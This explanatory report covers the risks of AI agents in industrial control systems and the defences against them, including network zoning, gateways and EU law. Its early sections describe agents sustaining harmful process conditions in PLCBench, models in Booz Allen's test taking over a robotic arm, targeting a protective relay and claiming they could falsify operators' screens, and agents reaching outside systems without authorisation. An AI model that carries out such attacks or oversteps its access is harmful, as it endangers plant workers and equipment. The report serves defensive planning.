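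### Why an accepted write may do no harm

In 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant variable without sustaining the harmful condition. This can happen with the heater, where the goal was to keep the temperature above 130 °C for 30 seconds. Above 135 °C, the control program switches the heater off and the fan on until the temperature falls below 110 °C.

According to the published equations, the simulated heater gains about 1.9 °C a second at full power in this range, and the fan removes about 1.6 °C a second. If an agent left the heater at full power, the temperature would rise from 130 to 135 °C in 2.6 seconds and fall back in 3.1 seconds, so it would stay above 130 °C for less than six seconds even though the controller accepted every write.

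The protection still left a gap, because the harmful temperature range began five degrees below the trip point. In 20 of the 36 runs with a relevant write to the heater, the agent kept the temperature in that range long enough to cause harm.

The heated tank's control program had a different gap. When the level rises too far, the program shuts the inlet and opens the drain but leaves the heater unchanged. The agents' goal required a high level and a high temperature at the same time, and they sustained both in 19 of 34 runs with a relevant write. Limits on single tags, like otgate's, would have the same weakness. With the four connected tanks, the agents had to keep one tank nearly full and another about half full, and did so in 11 of 33 such runs.

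Better measurements helped the agents sustain the goal once they had made a relevant write. The team repeated 90 runs and gave the agents extra readings from inside the process, the state of the control loops and short summaries of recent behaviour. The agents found and read the controllers exactly as often as before, but among runs with a relevant write, the share that sustained the goal rose from 38 of 86 (44%) to 57 of 89 (64%). An agent that sees only the final temperature probably has trouble distinguishing a write that had no effect from one that another part of the controller counteracted.

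The readings that help a working agent avoid overshooting would also help a hijacked agent cause harm. Zhou and colleagues advise against automatically giving write permission to everyone who receives detailed measurements. A plant owner could let one agent read everything and advise, while a separate program with few inputs writes to the controllers.

The 64% figure is therefore more relevant to a hijacked plant agent, which starts with tag names and good readings, than the overall success rate of 31%. Neither figure is a forecast for a real plant, because the tests had no operators to intervene and no gateway. Zhou and colleagues also did not test the defences they recommend, which are limiting engineering connections to approved computers, authenticating sessions where the equipment allows it, and watching for failed connection attempts. Watching for failed attempts could have worked well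 here, since 40 of the 48 runs that found the Beckhoff service but never read from it used all 100 actions.

### Booz Allen's test factory

The PLCBench agents were given a controller's address. But in a test reported in October 2026 by Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting and technology company, the models first had to find the equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that represented a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, in layered network zones.

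The models met all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the network's outer boundary into the control zone and start acting there. In another, the models found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the models had to wait for a person's approval before exploiting any weakness or causing any physical effect. The test therefore doesn't demonstrate an unattended attack. The approval requirement matters less for judging what the models could do for an attacker, who would approve every step. InfoCom also cites The Register's report that Booz Allen used two models and declined to name them.

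InfoCom reports that firewalls, network separation and security software on the computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start. In other cases the models found another method or route. Help Net Security notes that the models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, though owners can change the passwords.

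One model also identified a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers when it senses an electrical fault. The model flagged it as safety-critical and worked out a possible way to take control of it. A device that protects people or equipment needs to be unreachable from the network that a hijacked agent can search.

Booz Allen's evidence is weaker than PLCBench's. The company chose the objectives and the environment, and Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that independent teams would need to repeat the test to show how widely the results apply. Some attempts failed along the way, so the eight objectives met are not a success rate. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, having launched a product for defending against autonomous AI a month earlier (Booz Allen, 2026).

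Intruders already use AI in the early stages of such attacks. In May 2026 the security company Dragos reported an intrusion into Mexican government organisations in which commercial AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route to control equipment. According to Help Net Security, nobody found evidence that the intruder reached the controls. Agents under test in 2026 also reached real outside systems without authorisation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes one such incident involving a company's production network.

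### What a compromised gateway would expose

During the SCADA test, a model found a gateway with live, authenticated sessions to 14 industrial devices in two process cells, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled that gateway could have sent commands to all 14 devices without logging in to any of them.

The model also reported that it could falsify the operators' screens while sending those commands. It did take over a control-room display, but Eurasia Review points out that the model only inferred that it could show false readings. The test did not show that a real operator would have been deceived.

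A gateway for AI agents concentrates risk in the same way. On the example reactor, a gateway like otgate holds the policy file, the account for the OPC UA server, the waiting approvals and the audit log. An attacker who takes over the gateway's computer can bypass the policy, approve requests and alter the log. The attacker can also feed the agent false temperatures, so that it requests heat the reactor doesn't need.

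The remaining protection has to come from other equipment. If the OPC UA server allows the gateway's account to write only the temperature setpoint, the attacker cannot use that account to open the feed valve. If the PLC itself rejects setpoints above 80 °C, that limit still applies. The interlocks and the safety instrumented system (SIS) are also unaffected, as long as they cannot be changed through the gateway. The owner can protect the log by sending each line to another computer immediately, and can give operators at least one temperature reading that doesn't pass through the gateway.

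Connecting fewer devices to each gateway also helps. With a separate gateway and separate passwords for each of the two process cells, a break-in at one gateway would have exposed the devices in one cell instead of all 14. The benefit is smaller if both gateways run the same software, because the same flaw may let the attacker into both.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial cybersecurity, describes how to plan such divisions. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. The owner divides the plant into zones, assesses the risks to each and decides what may pass through each conduit. The standard calls for separating business systems from control systems, and safety equipment from other control equipment.

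Each zone and conduit then gets a target security level. The levels describe the kind of attacker that the protection should withstand.

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources, industrial control skills and moderate motivation |
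| 4 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, extensive resources, industrial control skills and high motivation |

These levels are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels, which also run from 1 to 4, but unlike safety integrity levels, they don't specify a probability of failure. A level 3 zone has stronger defences than a level 2 zone, but the number doesn't indicate how often an attack will succeed. An owner can also set different levels for different requirements. The reactor's control zone might need level 3 for restricting data flow but only level 1 for confidentiality, because the solvent's temperature is useful to few outsiders.

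A working agent's mistake, such as a write to the wrong controller, is closest to the accidental violations of level 1. A hijacked agent belongs at a higher level, but AI makes it harder to decide which one, because the definitions of levels 3 and 4 refer to industrial control skills that used to be scarce. The PLCBench agents worked out unfamiliar controllers during the run, and according to InfoCom, Booz Allen believes such abilities could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. An owner who chose level 2 because few intruders understand PLCs should review that choice.

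The standard distinguishes the target level from the level a product is capable of and the level the installed system achieves. The achieved level needs checking, as a test on an office network shows. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with separate domains for corporate systems, administration and research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, but a router configuration error let the AI models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

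Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached their goal in the research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. The network contained no industrial equipment, so the result is not evidence about controllers. But a plant's firewalls can contain similar errors that a zone diagram will not show.

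### One-way links

A one-way link, also called a data diode, enforces the direction of flow in hardware. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the outer end, so a mistaken firewall rule cannot open a return path through it. NAMUR's NE 177 also requires data to flow only outward, but the equipment that enforces this can vary.

An OPC UA client normally reads a value by sending a request, which such a link would block from entering the plant. Software inside the plant therefore has to collect the measurements and send them out without a request, and software outside provides clients with a copy. The receiver can't request a lost message again, so the sender has to repeat data or add redundancy.

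If the only link points outward, the agent can give advice but cannot write setpoints. To let it write them, the owner has to add an inward link. Using a second diode for that link would add little protection against bad commands, because a diode does not filter by content and would pass a setpoint of 85 °C just as it would pass one of 75 °C.

A better arrangement is to send all measurements out through a one-way link and let only requests in through a gateway. The gateway doesn't have to handle the agent's many reads, so it can be a small program that accepts writes to one or two tags and is easier to inspect. When it checks a request, the gateway should read measurements directly from the plant, since the copy outside may be out of date.

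### Making the gateway the only route

The table shows such a layout for the reactor. Firewalls refuse every connection that it does not list.

| Zone | Equipment | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Business network | Agent and its tools | To the gateway, and to the copy of the plant's measurements |
| Buffer zone | Gateway, copy of the measurements | From the gateway to one OPC UA server |
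| Reactor control | OPC UA server, PLC, operators' screens | Measurements out through the one-way link |
| Safety | SIS and the workstation that programs it | Status signals out, nothing in |

IEC 62443 calls for zone boundaries to deny traffic by default from security level 2 upwards. The safety workstation belongs in the safety zone because the Triton attackers used one to reprogram the controllers.

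The gateway also needs its own computer and its own administrator accounts. If the agent can run commands on the gateway's computer, it may be able to edit the policy that limits it.

Everyday maintenance can create other routes, such as when a supplier installs a modem for remote support or an engineer connects a laptop to both networks. Owners can check for this by trying to open a harmless connection from the agent's computer to the OPC UA server and to each PLC. Every attempt should fail, and someone should repeat the test after each change to the network. The test won't find a route that goes through a third computer, so the owner also needs a current list of everything connected to more than one zone.

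Even a perfect layout leaves the permitted route open, as the next table shows.

| Failure | Effect of separation | Protection still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent searches the network for PLCs | Firewall blocks the search | Alerts on blocked attempts |
| Agent tries to write to a PLC through an older protocol | Firewall blocks the connection | Limits in the PLC, in case someone adds another route |
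| Agent tries to reprogram the SIS | No connection exists | Key switch in "Run" |
| Agent asks for a permitted temperature at the wrong stage of the batch | None | Interlock that checks the plant's state |
| Text in a maintenance record misleads the agent | None, if the agent may read the record | Tight limits on what the agent can write |
| Thermometer reads low | None | Independent sensor |
| Attacker takes over the gateway | Confines the attacker to the gateway's connections | Server permissions, PLC limits and the SIS |

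Network separation doesn't stop most mistakes by a working agent. The agent that kept moving blocks back and forth in the simulated factory used only permitted skills, and a firewall would have let all of its calls through. Separation does limit how many machines such a mistake can affect.

Separation also makes it easier to disconnect the agent. At security level 3 and above, IEC 62443 calls for a control system that can cut off all communication across its boundary, known as island mode. An owner can also set up a way to cut only the agent's connection to the gateway. Booz Allen's run took only 16 minutes, so it would be reasonable to make this cut automatic, for example after several blocked attempts to reach a PLC.

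The agent's last setpoint stays in effect after the cut, but a timer in the PLC can change it to a prepared value if the gateway's regular signal stops. On the reactor, that value would have to depend on the stage of the batch. Three of the four control programs in PLCBench had a related timer, which returned the controller to automatic operation after about three seconds of manual commands. In those three processes, the agents still sustained the harmful condition in 50 of the 103 runs with a relevant write. An owner therefore can't rely on a timer to stop an agent that is still connected.

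## Government guidance, AI safety standards and European law

Nearly all published advice on AI agents in control systems is voluntary. Owners in the European Union also have binding duties, which depend mainly on whether the agent performs a safety function. Two versions of the agent on the example reactor show the difference. A setpoint agent can write only the temperature setpoint, through a gateway that accepts 40 to 80 °C. A trip-limit agent can also change the 110 °C limit at which the safety instrumented system (SIS) cuts off the steam.

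### What nine agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It is written for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and the training that staff need.
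2. Consider whether the plant needs AI, and what it would mean for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and staged testing.
4. Build in human oversight and failsafes.

Under the second principle, an owner should first check whether an established technology would do the job. CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate this with a fictional generator, where the goals for AI are to predict failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The example also sets safety and security requirements, such as a low rate of false alarms. The owner of the reactor could likewise set a maximum number of SIS trips a year before buying an agent marketed as a way to shorten batches.

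The agencies also want contracts that let the operator switch AI features off and require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. They recommend testing the AI first on simple test systems, next on realistic setups with real hardware, and only then in production.

The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The advice still allows some such control and lets the owner decide where a person should step in, for example at each new stage of the batch or when the measured temperature passes a threshold, rather than at every setpoint.

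The agencies also call for a fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to use it. BCOOLER's fixed control program was such a fallback, and prepared setpoints in the PLC could do the same for the reactor. Operators would need a written procedure for running without the agent, because the agencies want AI failures included in existing safety and emergency plans.

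Logs should identify the AI agent separately from people and other machines. If the agent used an operator's account, an investigator who found a change to 78 °C at 3 a.m. could not tell whether the agent or the operator had made it. A gateway can cause the same problem because the OPC UA server records only the gateway's account. The gateway's own log must then identify the agent, as otgate's does.

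Owners who use a monitor to flag harmful commands from the agent should also compare its false alarm rate with how often harmful commands occur. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful commands but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It would produce about 22 false alarms for each harmful command it caught, and operators would probably start to ignore its alarms.

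The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They give two reasons: AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions, and it can invent plausible but false information. They don't define a safety decision, but changing a trip limit clearly is one.

Choosing a setpoint is harder to classify. If every value the gateway accepts is safe in the current plant state, the agent decides only how efficiently the reactor runs. If 80 °C is dangerous when the vessel holds a lot of unreacted feed, and only the agent takes the feed into account, the agent is making a safety decision. A language model also makes a safety decision when a gateway uses it to judge whether a request is safe.

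### Whether a gateway that accepts writes fits the advice

The agencies recommend pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI never needs persistent access into it. An advisory agent can work this way, but an agent that writes setpoints also needs a route into the network.

The advice leaves room for a gateway. It accepts "brokered" designs, in which an intermediary handles the exchange, and its stated aim is to keep the AI system from becoming a persistent attack path into the plant. The agencies also discuss AI that influences control directly, so they can't have meant to rule out every inward command. But they describe brokers as a way to move data out and don't explain how a broker should accept commands.

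Three designs for the reactor's gateway show how far a write path can follow the advice.

| Design | Inbound access | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent connects directly to the OPC UA server | Persistent, and as broad as the agent's account | Any write or read the account allows |
| Gateway in the buffer zone holds a permanent session with the server | Persistent for the gateway, none for the agent | Bad values within the policy, or misuse of the session after a break-in |
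| Program inside the plant collects requests from a queue outside | No inbound connection | Bad values within the policy, or a malformed request that exploits the program |

A direct connection conflicts with the advice. A gateway in the buffer zone follows it only in part, because an attacker who takes over the gateway inherits its session, as in Booz Allen's test factory. Having a system inside the plant collect the agent's requests fits the advice best, because the firewall can then refuse all incoming connections and a hijacked agent has no route to search the control network.

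Even so, a request for 80 °C reaches the reactor in all three designs, so the gateway still has to check each value against the state of the plant.

An owner can also make access less persistent by opening the write path only when the agent needs it. If the path opened for two minutes every hour, it would be available for 48 minutes a day. This schedule suits a slow reactor, but the agent could not respond while the path was closed, so cooling would depend on the plant's own controllers.

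### What the zero trust guide adds

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user, device or program gets access merely because it is inside the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with four other American government departments and agencies, applies it to control systems. Several of the guide's recommendations apply to AI agents, although it does not discuss AI and uses "agents" to mean monitoring programs installed on computers.

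The guide recommends setting read and write permissions for individual tags in PLCs and other control devices, so that the limits on an agent hold even if someone bypasses the gateway. It also recommends separating control systems from safety systems, which would keep both agents away from the SIS.

CISA advises treating any account that could compromise the plant's safety as privileged. An agent's write account usually meets that description, even if it can change only one setpoint. Privileged access should be recorded and, where safe, granted only when needed and for a limited time. Access from outside the OT network should also require multifactor authentication.

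Multifactor authentication makes little sense for software acting alone, because one break-in exposes both factors if the agent's computer stores the password and the program that generates the second code. A person could instead grant the agent write access at the start of a heating stage that expires when the stage ends. The guide also calls for multifactor authentication for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems, and notes that physical access is a common second factor. The key switch on a safety controller provides this factor.

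Another recommendation is formal management of change, in which engineers, safety specialists and operators review a proposed change, a manager authorises it, and staff back up the system immediately before and after. Writing 75 °C within an approved range is ordinary operation, but raising the top of that range to 85 °C changes the plant's protection and should go through this review. An owner would be wise to review a new version of the language model as well, because it may behave differently under the same instructions.

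The guide also covers detection. Engineers can define valid behaviour and set up alerts for anything else, including a system that communicates too often. Such an alert could have caught the agent that sent blocks back and forth in the simulated factory.

The response to an incident depends on which systems it affects. CISA says shutting down operations is a reasonable response to a compromised safety network, while a plant might keep running if the compromise is confined to a disconnected engineering workstation. If the reactor's owner found that an agent had changed the trip limit without authorisation, it would be safer to stop the batch in a controlled way, keeping the cooling and stirrer on.

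### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, offers a way to classify how much an agent affects functional safety, which advice on network access doesn't settle. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it without changes as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report provides information but sets no requirements. Established functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508, were not written for AI, and some standards explicitly forbid its use.

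The report's example scheme has six usage levels, which describe the AI's role. The last column applies them to the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | Agent changes the trip limit during a batch |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Model helps diagnose faults in the SIS |
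| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | Tool generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions by the function | Tool helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Setpoint agent changes how often the reactor reaches its trip limit |
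| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | Agent writes energy reports from exported data |

The setpoint agent normally belongs at level C. The report's example of this level is AI that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system.

A separate classification sorts the technology into three classes. Class I AI can be built and reviewed under existing functional safety standards. Class II AI needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to show that it has the required safety properties. For class III AI, no known methods are sufficient. Parts of one system can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

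The report does not assign language models to a class, but class III is the cautious choice for a general agent because its developers can't list all its possible inputs or show how it will respond. When the report was published in 2024, it found no suitable set of safety properties and methods for class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing safety standards apply regardless of the AI's class.

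An owner therefore has good reason to move the setpoint agent from level C to level D. To do so, the owner would have to show that no sequence of permitted writes could affect the demand rate on the SIS, however badly the agent behaved. The fixed range of 40 to 80 °C isn't enough. A verified limit in the PLC that falls as unreacted feed accumulates might be enough, if its designers also accounted for the cooling and for errors in estimating the unreacted feed. The report requires "sufficient" segregation but gives no numerical threshold, so the owner would have to argue in the hazard analysis that the segregation is sufficient.

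The scheme also allows learning during operation only at level D. At the other levels, a system may learn only during development, so a controller retrained every day, as BCOOLER was, would not be allowed at level C. A language-model agent's stored notes and instructions may change even when its underlying model is fixed. The scheme doesn't address this case directly, but a note that changes how the agent heats the reactor needs the same scrutiny as retraining.

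The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also describes a non-AI supervision function that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. Simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI behaves like the limiter and brings no benefit. For processes that respond slowly, the report suggests limits based on the plant's state, such as control barrier functions.

According to the report, human supervision has its own risks. In its example, an automated car slows down for black ice, and a driver who doesn't know about the ice takes over because the car seems too cautious. A reactor operator could make the same mistake by overriding slow heating without knowing how much unreacted feed is in the vessel. Requiring a person in the loop, as the nine agencies recommend, helps only if that person has the relevant measurements.

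### TS 22440 is still in development

ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a technical specification to succeed the technical report. A technical specification can set requirements in a field that is still developing. Part 1 of TS 22440 covers requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application.

The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record. A committee draft normally needs further revision and approval before publication, so an owner cannot yet expect a supplier to show compliance with a finished three-part series. A supplier that claims compliance with a draft should name the part and version.

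DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards institute, outlines the requirements in Part 1, which cover AI inside a safety function, safety functions without AI that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The requirements are meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. A gateway with fixed rules or an SIS that protects the reactor from an agent would fit the description of a safety function without AI, provided it met the applicable safety standard.

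Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. BSI also describes general material on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The scope includes all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. These descriptions don't establish what evidence a language-model agent would need, so they don't yet answer the question that TR 5469 left open for class III.

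### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, and an industrial agent can count as high-risk in two main ways.

The first concerns critical infrastructure, where Annex III lists AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent at a waterworks could fall under this heading, but one running the example reactor does not, because making chemicals is not listed, however dangerous the process.

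Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second half is broad enough that a pump controller meant to save electricity could meet it if a wrong command might burst a pipe.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, points to a narrower reading for infrastructure. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that schedules pumps to save energy does not directly protect anything, so its owner could argue that it is not a safety component. That argument is weaker if the owner has no independent protection against a bad command, because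 the agent's failure would then endanger people.

The other way AI can be high-risk is through a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. In the 2024 text, the AI must be a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. Annex I covers machinery and pressure equipment, among other products. The pressure equipment rules may matter for the reactor because they classify some temperature switches that shut equipment down as safety accessories.

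The Act's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a gateway like otgate is not an AI system. Other safety laws may still apply to it. A gateway that used a language model to block dangerous requests would be an AI system, and its protective purpose could make it a safety component.

The provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, must manage the system's risks, document it, make it keep logs automatically and test its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it in a safe state. Disconnecting the agent from the reactor would not meet the requirement for a safe stop if the agent's final setpoint kept heating the vessel.

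A plant owner can become a provider under the EU AI Act without selling anything, either by developing a high-risk agent and putting it into service under the owner's name, or by changing the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An owner who connects a general language model to a waterworks and gives it a protective task should expect to take on a provider's duties.

A company that only uses a high-risk system has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months. For critical infrastructure, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the high-risk label doesn't mean an independent body has tested the agent.

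### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), duties for Annex III systems, including those for critical infrastructure, begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

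The Omnibus also appears to affect how the Act applies to machines. In the political agreement of May 2026, negotiators planned to regulate AI in machinery through the Machinery Regulation, with added AI requirements, instead of applying the AI Act's high-risk duties directly. They also planned to clarify that a function which only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no safety risk. Machine builders should check both points in the consolidated Act before relying on the 2028 date.

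The clarification would help a setpoint agent only if its mistakes were harmless. Shortening batches counts as optimising performance, but an agent that can start a runaway reaction creates a safety risk whatever its purpose. The postponement doesn't suspend other laws. For example, a chemical site with large amounts of hazardous substances already has duties to prevent major accidents.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

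Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. It covers machines and separately sold safety components, which can now consist entirely of software. A safety component performs a safety function. Its failure endangers people, but the machine can run without it.

Annex I of the Regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer of either must have an independent organisation, called a notified body, assess conformity. For a machine, this requirement covers only the built-in system. One example could be a camera system that learns to recognise hands and stops a press when a hand is too close. Software that learns to run the same press more efficiently would not need this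 assessment if it had no part in the safety function.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that continue to learn after installation, or it could also include fixed models whose behaviour came from machine learning. Most language models' weights don't change during use, so the interpretation could determine whether a safety component built on one needs assessment by a notified body. A manufacturer should settle the question with that body before designing the product.

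Other requirements apply to the machine's control system and are set out in section 1.2.1 of Annex III:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving control system designed to work with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
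- People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

The ban on hazardous changes to safety limits is the most important of these for an agent that can change trip limits. For example, a press might have to stop within a set time when a guard opens, and an agent might be able to lengthen that time to avoid interruptions. A supplier could not justify this by showing that the agent usually chooses well, because the limit has to come from the risk assessment.

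The Regulation mainly governs new machines, but it can also apply to an owner who modifies an old one. A change counts as a substantial modification if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part. Connecting an agent can meet this test if the machine then needs new protective devices that require changes to its safety control system. A read-only connection normally would not meet it.

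Whether the Regulation covers the whole reactor depends on how the plant was built and sold. The motor-driven stirrer is more clearly machinery than the vessel and its pipes, where the pressure equipment rules may matter more. The owner should identify which laws apply to each piece of equipment before deciding which assessment the agent needs.

### Applying the rules to the two agents

The table assumes that both agents use a language model. The rows for EU law apply only where the plant or product is within the law's scope.

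| Source | Force | Setpoint agent | Trip-limit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Voluntary | Limit unsupervised control, provide a fallback and log the agent's identity | A language model almost certainly should not make this decision |
| April 2026 zero trust guide | Recommendations | Permission for one tag, with time-limited access | Keep away from the SIS, and require multifactor authentication for logic changes |
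| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Level C, or D if the owner can show it has no effect on the safety function | Level A1 if it changes the limit itself |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Binding from 2 December 2027 | High-risk if it counts as a safety component, which may be disputed | Very likely high-risk |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | No notified body for the agent if it has no safety function, but control system requirements apply | Changes that could create a hazard are prohibited, and a notified body may be needed |

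An owner can make some of the voluntary measures binding on a supplier by including them in the purchase contract. The contract could require that the agent use its own identity in every log and that the plant be able to run without the supplier's cloud service. It could also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that the owner has time to test the new version.

The owner can still use AI to review the trip limit without giving it authority over the SIS. The agent could analyse a copy of the plant's records and report that most trips at 110 °C followed a particular heating pattern. An engineer could then change that pattern or, if the hazard analysis supports it, propose a different limit. Any new limit would go through the plant's management of change process, and a person would have to turn the controller's key before anyone could load it.
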